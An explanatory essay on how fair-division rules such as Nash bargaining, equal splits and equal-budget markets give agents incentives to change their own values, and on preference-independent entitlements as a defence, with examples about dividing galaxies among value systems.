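# Preference-independent entitlements as a defense against strategic value modification

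## What is strategic value modification, and when does it pay?

Fair division is the branch of economics and mathematics that studies how to split resources among parties who want different things. Most of its rules base each party's share partly on what the parties want. If a party can choose what to want, such a rule gives it a reason to choose strategically. In strategic value modification, an agent actually changes its values, or hands its share to an agent with other values, because it expects a better result by its original values, the ones it held before the change. Whether the change succeeded is also judged by those original values.

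The problem matters most where the stock of resources is large and the division happens once. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) considers how factions with different goals might divide up the galaxies their descendants could reach. Tomasik thinks this would be easiest before the first self-replicating probes leave, since one round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster would take about 110 million years. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side has even odds of winning everything, each has an expected value of 50 out of 100. A compromise that keeps the species and large animals the ecologists care about most, and removes much of the rest, might be worth about 60 to each side.

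Such a bargain is an example of moral trade, Ord's (2015) term in *Moral Trade* for trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his opening example, a vegetarian starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty, and in return a friend who cares about poverty but not about animals gives up meat.

A value system is a set of goals that ranks possible uses of resources. A holder is the person or agent to whom a share of the resources belongs, whatever values it has, so it can keep its place in the division while its value system changes. Whether it has any reason to change its values depends on how the parties set the size of the shares. Tomasik expects them to base the shares on power, roughly the odds that each would win a fight. Bargaining theory mostly uses utility functions, which are numerical measures of how good each outcome is for each party, so a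 change of values can change the shares.

### Why an agent would change its own goals

An agent normally has good reason to protect its goals. Suppose it wants gardens and is considering whether to want statues instead. It still wants gardens when it makes this choice, so it judges the switch by how many gardens would result, and an agent that wants statues plants few gardens.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when this reasoning fails for an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The agent must expect that changing its utility function will lead to a better outcome as judged by the original function. This usually requires that the agent cares how other agents treat it and that they can observe at least part of its utility function.

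An agent may achieve its current goals better by acting as if it had different ones. Miller and colleagues ask why it would then change its goals instead of only its behavior. They answer that other agents may respond to its goals as well as its behavior. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless your utility function changes, so pretending doesn't help. A division rule can create the same pressure without any threat. If the parties inspect one another's values and compute the shares from what they find, an agent can get the share that goes with other values only by having those values.

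### A rule that equalizes satisfaction

Two agents, A and B, divide one uniform resource of size 1. A receives x and B receives 1 − x. The egalitarian rule picks the largest shares that leave both equally satisfied. If both agents are linear, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last, then A's satisfaction is x and B's is 1 − x, so each receives 1/2.

Now A modifies itself to be harder to please, so that every unit gives it half as much satisfaction as before. The condition becomes x/2 = 1 − x, and A gets x = 2/3. By its original values, A is a third better off than it was with 1/2.

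The rule lets A reduce its satisfaction per unit below one half. If A reduces it to k, A's share is 1/(1 + k), so with k = 1/10 it gets 10/11 of the resource. B can do the same. If both halve their satisfaction per unit, they each get 1/2 again, and either can then gain by going further. Without a lower limit on k, this race has no end point. The total stays the same throughout, so by their original values the two agents jointly gain nothing and lose whatever they give up to make the modifications.

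One fix is to measure each agent's satisfaction as a fraction of what it would get from the whole resource. An agent that modifies itself to get half as much from every unit also gets half as much from the whole, so the fraction stays the same and the agent gains nothing. Economists call a rule with this property scale invariant. It prevents agents from benefiting from the crudest kind of modification, rescaling their utility functions, but they may still benefit from changing the shape of those functions.

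### Nash bargaining and the shape of utility

The best-known scale-invariant rule is the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the division that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains in utility over what each would have without an agreement (here, nothing). Doubling one agent's utility function doubles this product at every division, so the same division still maximizes it.

Suppose that A has diminishing returns, with utility √x, so it needs four times as much of the resource to be twice as well off. B's utility is still linear. The rule then maximizes √x · (1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/3, so A gets half as much as B. A gets less because the product rises whenever a transfer raises one agent's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. From an equal split, moving one hundredth of the resource from A to B raises B's utility by about 2 percent and lowers A's by only about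 1 percent. The two percentages are equal, at about 1.5, when A's share has fallen to 1/3.

If A becomes linear, the rule maximizes x(1 − x) and A gets 1/2. By A's original values, its outcome rises from √(1/3), about 0.58, to √(1/2), about 0.71, an improvement of about 22 percent. This time, A gains by coming to value each additional unit of resources as much as the last.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same weakness as Nash's rule. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could each hope for, and under it A gets about 0.38 with square-root utility and 1/2 with linear utility. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, cites a general result from 1981 that covers both rules. In two-party bargaining, an agent does better if its opponent is replaced by one with the same ranking of outcomes but a more concave utility function, meaning that its returns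 diminish faster. Economists interpret concavity as risk aversion, so under these rules a party gets less when others know it is risk-averse.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, asked what happens when both parties exploit this. As Gómez (2003) explains in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, when there is a single good, both parties want more of it, so neither can lie about its ranking of outcomes and each can distort only the curvature of its utility. If the parties may claim only concave or linear functions, each does best by claiming the least concave one, whatever the other does. With one good, that function is linear, and Nash's rule then splits the good equally. In the example above, B's utility was already linear, so only A changes its claim, and B's share drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Gómez therefore describes the outcome as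 biased toward the more risk-averse party.

This result depends on the ban on convex claims. A convex utility function has increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent with such a function, who values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size and would rather have a 50 percent chance of all the matter than half of it for certain. Gómez lifts the ban and lets a coin toss decide who takes everything when the two claims are incompatible. No single claim is then best against every opponent. In an example whose true utilities reduce to the square-root and linear functions used here, A can end up with any share between 1/4 and 1/2. At 1/4, A's utility equals its expected utility from the coin toss, and at 1/2, the same is true of B.

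The outcome within that range depends on who can commit first. If B can credibly commit to a suitable convex function, it can hold A down to 1/4. Such commitments are hard to make credible in ordinary negotiation, but an agent could make one by rewriting its own values and proving that it has done so. Verifiable self-modification may therefore make this problem worse than it is among people.

### Lying and really changing

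Most of this literature is about agents that misreport their preferences without changing them. Much of it also applies to agents that do change them, because a rule whose only input is preferences assigns the same bundle whether an agent has certain preferences or only claims to have them.

The liar still uses the bundle to serve its original values. An agent that really changed has, in effect, passed the same bundle to a successor with the new values. Judged by the original values, a real change is therefore never better than the corresponding lie and is often worse. So if a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no holder can gain by misreporting its preferences, no holder can gain by really changing them either. The converse does not hold, because under some rules a holder would gain from lying but not from really changing.

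In both examples, changing its values can benefit an agent even if its successor spends part of the larger share on things the agent didn't originally value. Under the egalitarian rule, A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the successor devotes a fraction q of that share to things A originally valued, A benefits when 2q/3 exceeds 1/2, so q must be above 3/4. In the Nash example, the share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so q must be above 2/3. An agent that would have to give up its main purpose to get the larger share should therefore keep its values, while one that can change the curvature of its utility and still want the same things loses much less.

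Even that kind of change can backfire. Suppose A has made itself linear and received 1/2 of the resource, and someone then offers it a 55 percent chance of the whole resource in exchange for its share. The linear successor accepts because 0.55 is more than 0.5. But by A's original square-root values, the gamble is worth 0.55, which is less than the half share (0.71) and less than the 1/3 that A would have had without any modification (0.58). An agent that had only pretended to be linear would have refused the bet.

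Lying about one's values is therefore better than changing them wherever the lie works. Changing them becomes attractive when the other parties can check, which is the observability condition that Miller and colleagues describe. Better inspection therefore prevents lying but doesn't remove the incentive to change one's values.

### Building the manipulation into the rule

A reasonable demand on a division rule is that no party can gain, as judged by its original values, by modifying those values in advance. One simple way to try to meet this demand is to create a new rule that works out how each party would want to modify its values under an existing rule, then applies the existing rule to the modified values. The parties then have no reason to make the changes themselves, since the new rule already includes them. This works when a single good is divided under Nash's rule and convex utilities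 are excluded, in which case the new rule is an equal split.

With several different resources it works less well, because the modification that suits one party depends on what the others do. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) considers two agents who divide several goods and can report any increasing, concave utility functions. According to Kıbrıs's summary, for a large class of bargaining rules, the equilibria in which both agents report linear functions lead to the same divisions as a market in which both have equal budgets, buy according to their true preferences, and cannot demand more of a good than exists. Sobel's later paper, *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (2001), shows that for any number of agents, these market outcomes are also equilibria under a rule that rescales everyone's utility to a common range and maximizes the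 sum.

So rules based on different ideas of fairness can end up at equal budgets once the parties manipulate them. Relying on manipulation to get there would be a mistake, because other equilibria exist, and Kıbrıs warns that manipulated outcomes can be inefficient, meaning that some other division would be better for one agent and worse for none. Real changes of value raise a further problem. In these equilibria all the agents report the same linear function, so many divisions tie under the bargaining rule, and the agents' own suggestions break the tie. A lying agent suggests the bundle it truly prefers, but an agent that has really become linear no longer has that preference, so it has no reason to suggest what its original values would have chosen.

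The proposed defense is to openly adopt such a starting point and set the size of each holder's claim on the resources, called its entitlement, without reference to anyone's values. Values then affect only which resources fill the claim, so a holder cannot enlarge its claim by making itself harder to satisfy.

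## What makes an entitlement independent of preferences?

An entitlement can depend on values in three ways, and ruling out one may not rule out the others. The budget condition requires that a holder's budget stay the same when its values change. The budget is the amount the holder can spend or, under a rule without money, what its bundle would cost at market prices. The menu condition requires the same of the holder's menu, which is the set of bundles it can choose from. The holder condition requires that the entitlement belong to the holder and not to its value system, so that the entitlement's size does not depend on how many others share the holder's values.

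### One share per person or one per value system

Suppose 100 people divide a stock of resources. Ninety-nine hold value system X, one holds Y, and they agree to give each value system an equal share, so X and Y get 1/2 each. One X-holder then adopts Z, a close variant of X. The three value systems now get 1/3 each, so the combined share of X and Z is 2/3, up from the 1/2 that X had before.

Z doesn't have to be very close to X. If Z's holder devotes a fraction q of its third to things that X values, the total for X is 1/3 + q/3, which exceeds 1/2 whenever q is above 1/2. Other X-holders can then adopt variants of their own. With m versions of X, the X-like total is m/(m + 1), which reaches 99/100 when all 99 people hold different versions. The lone Y-holder cannot do the same, because it has no one to convert.

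The parties could group similar value systems and give each group one share. But someone has to decide how similar two value systems must be to count as one, and whatever threshold they choose, an X-holder may gain by changing its values just enough to cross it.

With one share per person, the X-holders start with 99/100 and the Y-holder with 1/100. An X-holder who adopts Z keeps their 1/100, and nobody else's share changes. By the standards of X, the switch gains nothing and loses whatever part of that 1/100 is now spent differently. The X-holders would also have ended up with 99/100 if each value system got an equal share and they raced to invent new versions of X, so equal shares per value system protect Y only as long as nobody exploits them.

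The holder condition allows unequal shares. The parties could give the Y-holder half of everything by name, as long as that person keeps it after converting to X. But the condition does require a fixed list of holders. Otherwise, an X-holder that can no longer gain by inventing new values could gain by creating new claimants instead.

### Curvature as a hidden budget

A rule can treat each person as one party and still make each person's budget depend on their values, even if the rule doesn't involve money. Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the parties' utilities, is an example. With several resources, the curvature of an agent's utility determines the size of its budget, and its ranking of bundles determines what it buys.

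To see why, suppose an agent receives quantities x and y of two resources. Its utility is f(x, y) raised to the power k. The function f is concave and has degree one, which means that doubling both quantities doubles f. Linear functions and √(xy) both have degree one. The exponent k does not affect which of two bundles the agent prefers, but a smaller k makes returns diminish faster. Other agents may have different functions and exponents, and nobody gets anything if they fail to agree.

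Maximizing the product of utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, to which this agent contributes k · log f. At the maximum, shifting a little of a resource between two agents who both have some of it must leave the sum unchanged. An extra unit of that resource therefore adds the same amount to the sum whichever of them receives it. Call this amount p₁ for the first resource and p₂ for the second. If our agent has some of each, then

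k · (∂f/∂x) / f = p₁ and k · (∂f/∂y) / f = p₂.

Now treat p₁ and p₂ as prices. Multiplying the first equation by x and the second by y, and adding them, gives

k · (x · ∂f/∂x + y · ∂f/∂y) / f = p₁x + p₂y.

By Euler's theorem, the expression in brackets equals f when f has degree one. The left side is therefore k, and the right side is the cost of the agent's bundle, so the agent spends exactly k. The two equations also show that the agent gets the same extra utility from the last unit of money spent on either resource, so its bundle is the best that a budget of k can buy. The same steps work for any number of resources, including ones the agent doesn't want. Nash bargaining thus produces the same division as a market in which each agent's budget is proportional to its k.

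In the earlier example with a single resource, √x has k = 1/2 and the linear function has k = 1, so the budgets are in the ratio 1 to 2 and the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that raises its k from 1/2 to 1 doubles its budget while still wanting the same resources. If the parties ban convex functions, k cannot go above 1. Everyone who reports a linear function then has the same hidden budget, which helps explain why equal budgets appear in Sobel's results on manipulated bargaining.

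For utility functions of other shapes, an agent's hidden budget is the percentage by which its utility would rise if its whole bundle grew by 1 percent. This percentage can vary with the size of the bundle. If an agent is nearly satisfied and its utility would rise by only 0.1 percent, its hidden budget is a tenth of a linear agent's. Nash bargaining therefore penalizes agents that are easy to satisfy. An equal-budget market removes this penalty by giving every agent the same budget, regardless of how much its utility would rise.

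### The taxation principle

Equal budgets satisfy the budget condition by construction. The menu condition is harder to meet, and it determines whether a rule is strategyproof.

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) explains rules to one participant at a time in two steps. The first step uses everyone else's reports to determine the participant's menu, and the second uses the participant's own report to pick their favorite item from that menu. The paper's simplest example is a rule that matches applicants to institutions in a fixed order of priority. Each applicant's menu consists of the institutions that nobody ahead of them has taken. Applicants cannot change their own menus, so they do best by reporting their true rankings.

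According to the taxation principle, a rule is strategyproof if and only if every agent receives its favorite bundle from a menu that its own report cannot change.

Suppose a rule gives each agent an item from a menu that doesn't depend on the preferences it reports, and an agent that reports truthfully gets its favorite item on that menu. An agent that lies still receives something from the same menu, so it cannot do better by lying.

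Now suppose only that the rule is strategyproof. With everyone else's reports fixed, consider the set of bundles that the agent could get by making different reports. This set doesn't depend on the agent's actual report, because it covers every possible report. If the agent got anything less than its favorite bundle in the set by reporting truthfully, it could get that favorite by lying, and the rule would not be strategyproof. So the set is the menu that the principle requires.

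Hammond's *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (2004) takes the taxation principle from his 1979 paper on large economies. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the name to a 1981 paper by the economist Roger Guesnerie. The name comes from tax policy, where a tax system is strategyproof if and only if people whom the government cannot tell apart face the same budget constraint after all taxes and subsidies. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out that with a finite number of agents, the menu each agent faces may still depend on what the other agents report.

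Nash bargaining fails the test, because the agent with utility √x gets a larger share by claiming to be linear.

The principle does not require menus to be large or fair. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, note that a dictatorship satisfies it, with every outcome on the dictator's menu and only one on everyone else's. An equal split also satisfies it, because each holder's menu is a single bundle. They also compare strategyproof rules with one another. If switching from one such rule to another always adds options to an agent's menu and removes none, the switch never makes the agent worse off. The converse holds when any outcome could be an agent's unique favorite, as when each person receives one object. In such cases, the only way to improve on a strategyproof rule without losing strategyproofness is to add options to people's menus without removing any.

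### Why equal budgets do not fix the menu

Suppose two holders, A and B, each have 1 unit of artificial money to spend on land and energy, and one unit of each resource is for sale. If both spend half their money on each resource, the market clears when land and energy both cost 1 per unit. At those prices, A could afford all the land.

Now A's values change so that it wants to spend three quarters of its money on land, while B's spending stays the same. The price of land rises to 1.25 and that of energy falls to 0.75. A's budget is still 1 unit of money, but it could now buy at most four fifths of the land. The change in A's values has therefore changed its menu.

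The taxation principle requires A to receive its favorite bundle from the set it could bring about by varying its values while B's stay the same. That set is fixed under any rule, but a market doesn't guarantee A its favorite bundle from it. In a market, A receives the best bundle at the final prices, with no adjustment for A's own influence on those prices.

### When no holder can move prices

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, observe that the papers that find satisfactory strategyproof rules rely on either special preferences or an economy so large that no single lie matters. Economists model such a large economy as a continuum, in which agents are as numerous as the points on a line and each is a negligible part of the whole. Córdoba and Hammond (1998) explain in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* that one agent's report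 in a continuum has no effect on the overall distribution of preferences. Market prices depend only on that distribution, so the agent cannot change them or the menu of bundles it can afford, and the market is strategyproof. Large finite markets only approximate this.

Conversely, Hammond shows that under his assumptions, the only rules for a continuum of agents that are both strategyproof and efficient are markets in which everyone faces the same linear prices, meaning that each unit costs as much as the last. Each agent may also receive or pay a transfer, which can depend on who the agent is but not on its preferences or other private characteristics. Hammond published a first version in 1979, and the current one draws on corrections by Champsaur and Laroque (1982) in *A Note on Incentives in Large Economies*.

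At an efficient division, all agents are willing to exchange land for energy at the same rate, since two agents with different rates could both gain from a swap. This common rate serves as a price, so every bundle has a market value. Suppose agents with certain preferences received more valuable bundles than agents with slightly different preferences. An agent with a less valuable bundle could then get a more valuable one by reporting the other preferences. The new bundle would have slightly the wrong proportions for it, but this loss shrinks with the square of the difference in preferences, while the gain in market value shrinks only in proportion to the difference. If the preferences are close enough, the agent therefore gains by lying. So under a strategyproof rule, market value cannot differ between agents with nearly the same preferences, and if small steps connect all possible preferences,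 it cannot depend on preferences at all.

This reasoning needs several assumptions:

- Preferences are convex and smooth, so that at given prices each agent has a single best bundle, which shifts gradually as prices, wealth or tastes change.
- No agent's bundle lies at the very edge of what is feasible for it.
- Enough extra wealth eventually outweighs any fixed bundle.
- Gradual changes can turn any possible set of preferences into any other.

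Hammond shows what happens without the last of these. His example has two goods, books and conspicuous consumption, and two kinds of people, scholars and prodigals. The rule gives prodigals bundles with a higher market value, yet no scholar wants to pass for a prodigal, because a prodigal's bundle contains too few books.

Hammond's diagram has no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose each good costs 1 per unit. A scholar's utility is b^0.9 · c^0.1, where b is books and c is consumption, and a prodigal's is b^0.1 · c^0.9. A scholar with a budget of 1 buys 0.9 books and 0.1 units of consumption, while a prodigal with a budget of 2 buys 0.2 books and 1.8 units of consumption. The scholar gets a utility of about 0.72 from its own bundle and would get only about 0.25 from the prodigal's. Prodigals' budgets would have to be nearly six times as large as scholars' before a scholar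 preferred the prodigal's bundle. The rule is efficient and strategyproof, and it offers everyone the same menu of two bundles, but it fails the budget condition.

Suppose there are also people with all the tastes in between, and budgets fall evenly from 2 to 1 as the fraction they want to spend on books rises from 10 to 90 percent. Someone who wants to spend half on books has a budget of 1.5, but would get 1.625 by claiming to want 40 percent. Buying in the wrong proportions lowers this person's utility by about 2 percent and the larger budget raises it by about 8 percent, so the person gains by lying. A rule that sets budgets by values is therefore safe only while the value systems people can claim under it are far apart.

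Transfers may still differ between people for other reasons. Hammond mentions date of birth, which governments record and pension systems use. If the rule has to treat everyone alike, all transfers are the same, and because they must add up to zero, each is zero. When holders each start with the same fraction of a common stock, the equal-budget market is therefore the only efficient and strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike.

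### When holders can trade afterward

The scholars-and-prodigals rule also fails if people can trade after the division. A scholar who claims to be a prodigal receives 0.2 books and 1.8 units of consumption. If the scholar then trades 1.6 units of consumption for 1.6 books, it has 1.8 books and 0.2 units of consumption, twice what it would have received by reporting honestly.

Hammond (1987), in *Markets as Constraints*, looks for divisions that no finite group of agents can exploit by combining lies with hidden trades. He again assumes a continuum of agents. A division meets this condition if everyone faces the same linear prices for tradable goods and people whom the planner cannot tell apart have identical budget sets. Suppose a group could make every member better off. Each member would prefer its new bundle to the best one it could afford, so the new bundle must cost more than its budget.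 Whatever it obtained by lying cost no more than its budget, so it must have received goods of positive net value in the hidden trades. This cannot be true of every member, because the members trade only with one another.

Under further assumptions, these conditions are also necessary. *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (Hammond, 1998) extends the result to rules that treat people differently, where each person's spending limit may depend on who they are but not on private characteristics such as preferences. Hammond assumes that agents can always find a slightly different bundle of tradable goods they prefer, and he adds technical conditions on which bundles are feasible. He doesn't need to assume that the rule is efficient or that gradual changes connect all preferences.

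This version better suits a division of long-lasting resources, since the parties could hardly police every later exchange between holders. A holder that can resell what it receives cares about the market value of its bundle as well as the contents, so any link between its values and that market value gives it a reason to change its values. Hammond's results allow nonlinear prices only for things that holders cannot pass on to one another.

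## When is an equal split enough?

Under an equal split, every holder receives the same fraction of every resource, regardless of what they want. If there are 100 holders, an agent that rewrites its values before the division still gets one hundredth of everything, so it gains nothing by rewriting them. The rule meets the budget and menu conditions automatically, and it meets the holder condition if the parties fix the list of holders in advance.

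In exchange, the rule does not account for holders who may want different resources. It also works only if someone can tell what an equal fraction is without consulting anyone's values.

### What counts as the same fraction

A planner can split several resources equally by dividing each one evenly if each is fungible, meaning that any unit is as good as any other for every holder. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, call this rule trivially strategyproof and fair. When a resource varies from place to place, economists model it as a cake, a line from 0 to 1 along which each agent's value per unit of length can change. A rule is proportional if each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the cake's total value, as measured by its own report. Bu, Song and Tao prove that no deterministic rule for dividing a cake is both strategyproof and proportional,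 even with only two agents who want every part of the cake, and even if the rule may throw some of it away.

The planner must learn from the agents which stretches of cake are uniform, so an agent may gain by lying. Suppose the cake is a strip of space running outward from Earth. A values the near half at 3/2 per unit of length and the far half at 1/2, while B values the whole strip evenly. The planner cuts the strip wherever either agent reports a change in value, then gives A the nearer half of each stretch and B the farther half. If A is honest, there are two stretches, and A gets the first and third quarters of the strip, worth 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 to A. If A claims to value everything evenly, there is one stretch, and A gets the whole near half, worth 3/4 by A's true values.

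The planner could toss a coin to decide who gets the nearer halves. A's expected value is then 1/2 whatever it reports. But lying replaces a certain 1/2 with an even chance of 3/4 or 1/4, so an agent that likes risk would still lie. Bu and colleagues raise this problem with randomized rules and add that a trustworthy source of randomness is hard to find.

A planner could also cut the strip into thin slices and deal them out in turn without asking anyone. This is strategyproof, and it is nearly proportional if values change slowly along the strip. The theorem doesn't exclude this method because it covers values that can jump anywhere, including values concentrated on the slices an agent doesn't get. However, the method leaves every holder with scattered territory. *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (Menon and Larson, 2017) shows that if each share must be one connected piece,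 no deterministic strategyproof rule is even approximately proportional.

Instead of dividing assets, holders can own equal shares in a common fund. A summary of a talk hosted by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, describes equal dividends from public natural resources, with Alaska as a working example. According to the summary, the headcount for the first dividend must be taken at a single moment, because people could otherwise gain by having more children or moving in. The shares are identical by design, but someone still has to decide what the fund produces or sells. If those decisions follow the holders' values, a holder may be able to influence them by changing its own values.

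Resources of different kinds are also interchangeable if every value system trades them off at the same rate. If everyone considers one near galaxy as good as two far ones, a planner can give one holder a near galaxy and another two far ones, and neither will prefer the other's share. The planner should fix this rate in advance, because if the planner recalculates it from current values, a holder may gain by changing its values to shift the rate.

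### The near-and-far example

Now suppose the holders disagree about the rate. There is one unit of near galaxies and one unit of far galaxies. A values the near unit at 3 and the far unit at 1, and B values the near unit at 1 and the far unit at 3. Both holders' valuations are linear, so half a unit is worth half as much.

An equal split gives each holder half of both resources, worth 3/2 + 1/2 = 2. If each holder received its favorite resource instead, each would have 3. Ignoring preferences therefore leaves each holder with 1 less. Each would gain that amount by swapping half-units. For example, A would give up far galaxies worth 1/2 to it and receive near galaxies worth 3/2.

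*Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior* (Cheung, 2016) studies the general case of this setting, with two linear agents and two divisible resources, and scales each agent's values to add up to 1. An equal split gives each agent 1/2, for a total of 1. If A assigns a fraction t₁ of its total value to near galaxies and B assigns t₂, giving each resource to the agent that values it more raises the total to 1 + |t₁ − t₂|. In the example, t₁ = 3/4 and t₂ = 1/4, so the totals are 1 and 1.5, the same ratio as 2 to 3.

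The loss from an equal split therefore depends on how differently the holders trade off near galaxies against far ones, not on how much they disagree about what to do with a galaxy. Two holders who consider each other's plans worthless still lose nothing if t₁ and t₂ are the same.

Cheung's formula can overstate how much the holders could gain by agreement. Suppose both mainly want near galaxies, with t₁ = 0.9 and t₂ = 0.8. The highest total is 1.1, but reaching it means giving A all the near galaxies and leaving B with 0.2, less than the 0.5 it gets from an equal split. If both must do at least as well as under an equal split, the highest total is 1.0625, with A getting five eighths of the near galaxies and B getting the rest along with all the far ones.

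With two linear holders, an equal split always achieves at least half of the highest possible total. With more holders it can do much worse. If 100 holders each want a different galaxy and nothing else, an equal split gives each of them 1 percent of what it could have had.

### Why some value systems have little to trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, ask how much groups with different moral views could gain from trade in the far future. They list four differences that could keep trade worthwhile even with very advanced technology:

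- **Kind of resource.** Some groups may want rocky planets they can live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space.
- **Location.** Some may care especially about our own solar system.
- **Time.** Some may want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people alive today, while others don't mind waiting.
- **Risk.** Some may be more willing to accept a risk that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

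Different forecasts are a common reason for trade today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to matter less once everyone has superintelligent advice.

They are much less optimistic about trade between views that are linear in resources and do not discount the future. One such view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific and nearly worthless according to another, so a compromise would achieve little more than letting the holders of each view use their own share. People whose views look similar may have especially little to offer each other. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and either could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

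The near-and-far example shows that linearity and patience are not enough for this conclusion. A and B are both linear, and neither needs to discount the future, yet each could gain 50 percent from trade. Linearity removes differences in attitudes to risk, and not discounting removes differences in time preference, but differences over location and kind can remain. The argument is strongest for views on which only the amount built or computed matters, wherever it happens. Under such views, a galaxy's value would depend on its usable matter and energy, so their trade-offs would be similar and an equal split would sacrifice little value. A view that favors computation and one that favors statues might still differ on the relative value of energy and matter, unless technology makes it easy to convert one into the other.

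Holders of linear views also have the most to gain from strategic value modification when the rules let values affect the size of a share. They consider twice the resources twice as good, while a holder satisfied by a small share has little reason to seek a bigger one. So an equal split may involve the smallest loss where it removes the strongest incentive to modify values.

Such views may also become more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people who control the future's resources could be millions or billions of times richer than people today. Someone that rich can satisfy every desire that levels off and will spend the rest on whatever has the most slowly diminishing returns. This spending need not be altruistic, since a person could simply want to own as many galaxies as possible. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill names the spread of linear preferences as one of three big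 challenges for moral compromise.

Holders with the same trade-offs can still sometimes gain by cooperating. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "hybrid goods", which satisfy two views with the same resources. Someone who values only bliss and someone who mainly values wisdom could create a society of blissful, wise beings. If each considered this society 80 percent as good as their ideal society, pooling their resources would give each 80 percent of their ideal, compared with 50 percent if each used half the resources alone. Holders may also gain by jointly contributing to things they all value, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues.

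Increasing returns create another exception. Tomasik's agent with squared returns gets only a quarter of the maximum value from half the matter, so two such agents would both rather toss a coin for all of it.

### When near and far matter more

*Convergence and Compromise* also describes a case where trade would help a great deal. Most people might want a future that fits common-sense ethics, while a smaller group wants to maximize total well-being. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took every other reachable galaxy, both could get nearly everything they wanted.

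The online essay *Stratified Utopia* develops this picture by distinguishing "mundane" values, such as raising children and being admired by one's peers, from "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total well-being. Mundane values concern the near future and benefit little from resources beyond a human scale, while exotic values count all times equally and benefit in proportion to the resources available. The essay proposes using the region around Earth for mundane values and distant galaxies for exotic ones, which might give each side 99 percent of what it wants.

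A footnote in the essay uses a more extreme version of the near-and-far example, in which each side values its preferred resource 100 times as much as the other resource. An equal split is then worth 50.5 to each side, while giving each its preferred resource is worth 100. However, these figures are correct only if mundane values are linear, which doesn't fit the essay's description of them. If half of the nearby resources is more than enough to satisfy mundane values, they lose almost nothing under an equal split. Nearly all of the loss falls on the exotic side, which gets about half of the distant galaxies instead of all of them.

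The essay puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5 percent, based on multiplying rough probabilities for four premises, and says these figures could easily change. It gives a 45 percent chance to the premise that people with mundane values and people with exotic values will still want different resources when the division takes place. Attachment to particular places, such as Jerusalem or the Ganges, supports this premise. But people who care about status may want distant galaxies to outrank their neighbors, and people who tell an AI to make them as much money as possible may end up competing for those galaxies too. If mundane values change in this way, both sides will want the same things and an equal split will give up less.

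Commenters on the essay doubt that the compromise would work. One points out that some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others. For example, one person may see wild nature as full of horrific suffering, while another would find life in a fully AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The author replies that people who worry about wild nature on this scale usually care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth, but admits having no good answer for a value system concerned only with suffering on Earth. The author also raises the harder case of contested holy sites. Some people long for a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, but building it would mean tearing down the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which others would grieve to lose. An equal split doesn't help because half the site is worth less than half as much as the whole to either side.

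The same commenter suspects that the proposed utopia would waste more than 90 percent of the universe's potential value. Most resources are far away, so the amount wasted depends heavily on how holders with different exotic values divide the distant galaxies among themselves. If they all value those galaxies at similar rates, splitting that region equally would lose little value, even when trade between near and far resources would be very valuable.

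### Keeping the split equal

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 blog post, proposes giving everyone an allocation of space resources and banning all transfers, including thousand-year leases and the use of allocations as collateral. It treats galaxies as largely interchangeable stores of negentropy (roughly, the capacity to do useful work) that could support more years of life. The post concedes that the ban would block trades that benefit both sides, but predicts that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the output to Earth. In the near-and-far example, each holder is worse off by 1 under the ban unless A can turn far galaxies into something almost as good as near ones.

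Without a ban, A and B could swap and reach 3 each. Some deals between galaxies would be hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of someone on Earth who learns only 2 million years later that a trading partner in the Andromeda galaxy has broken their agreement. Exchanging the galaxies themselves before anyone leaves would avoid much of this problem. But the terms of any exchange depend on what the holders want, so with trade a holder might again be able to shift those terms by changing its values.

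## How do equal budgets and market prices divide resources?

An equal-budget market gives every holder the same spending power and lets each spend it on the resources it values most. The planner gives each holder one unit of artificial money, which is worthless outside the market, and then looks for prices at which the holders' choices fit together:

1. The planner announces a price for each resource.
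2. Each holder names its favorite bundle among those that cost no more than one unit of money.
3. The planner adds up the requests, raises the price of any resource that holders want more of than exists, and lowers the price of any resource with some left over.
4. Once the requests match the supplies, the holders pay and receive their bundles. Nobody trades before then.

*Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) credits the general model, in which budgets may differ, to the economist Irving Fisher, who introduced it in 1891 with a hydraulic analogy. When all budgets are equal, economists call the result competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

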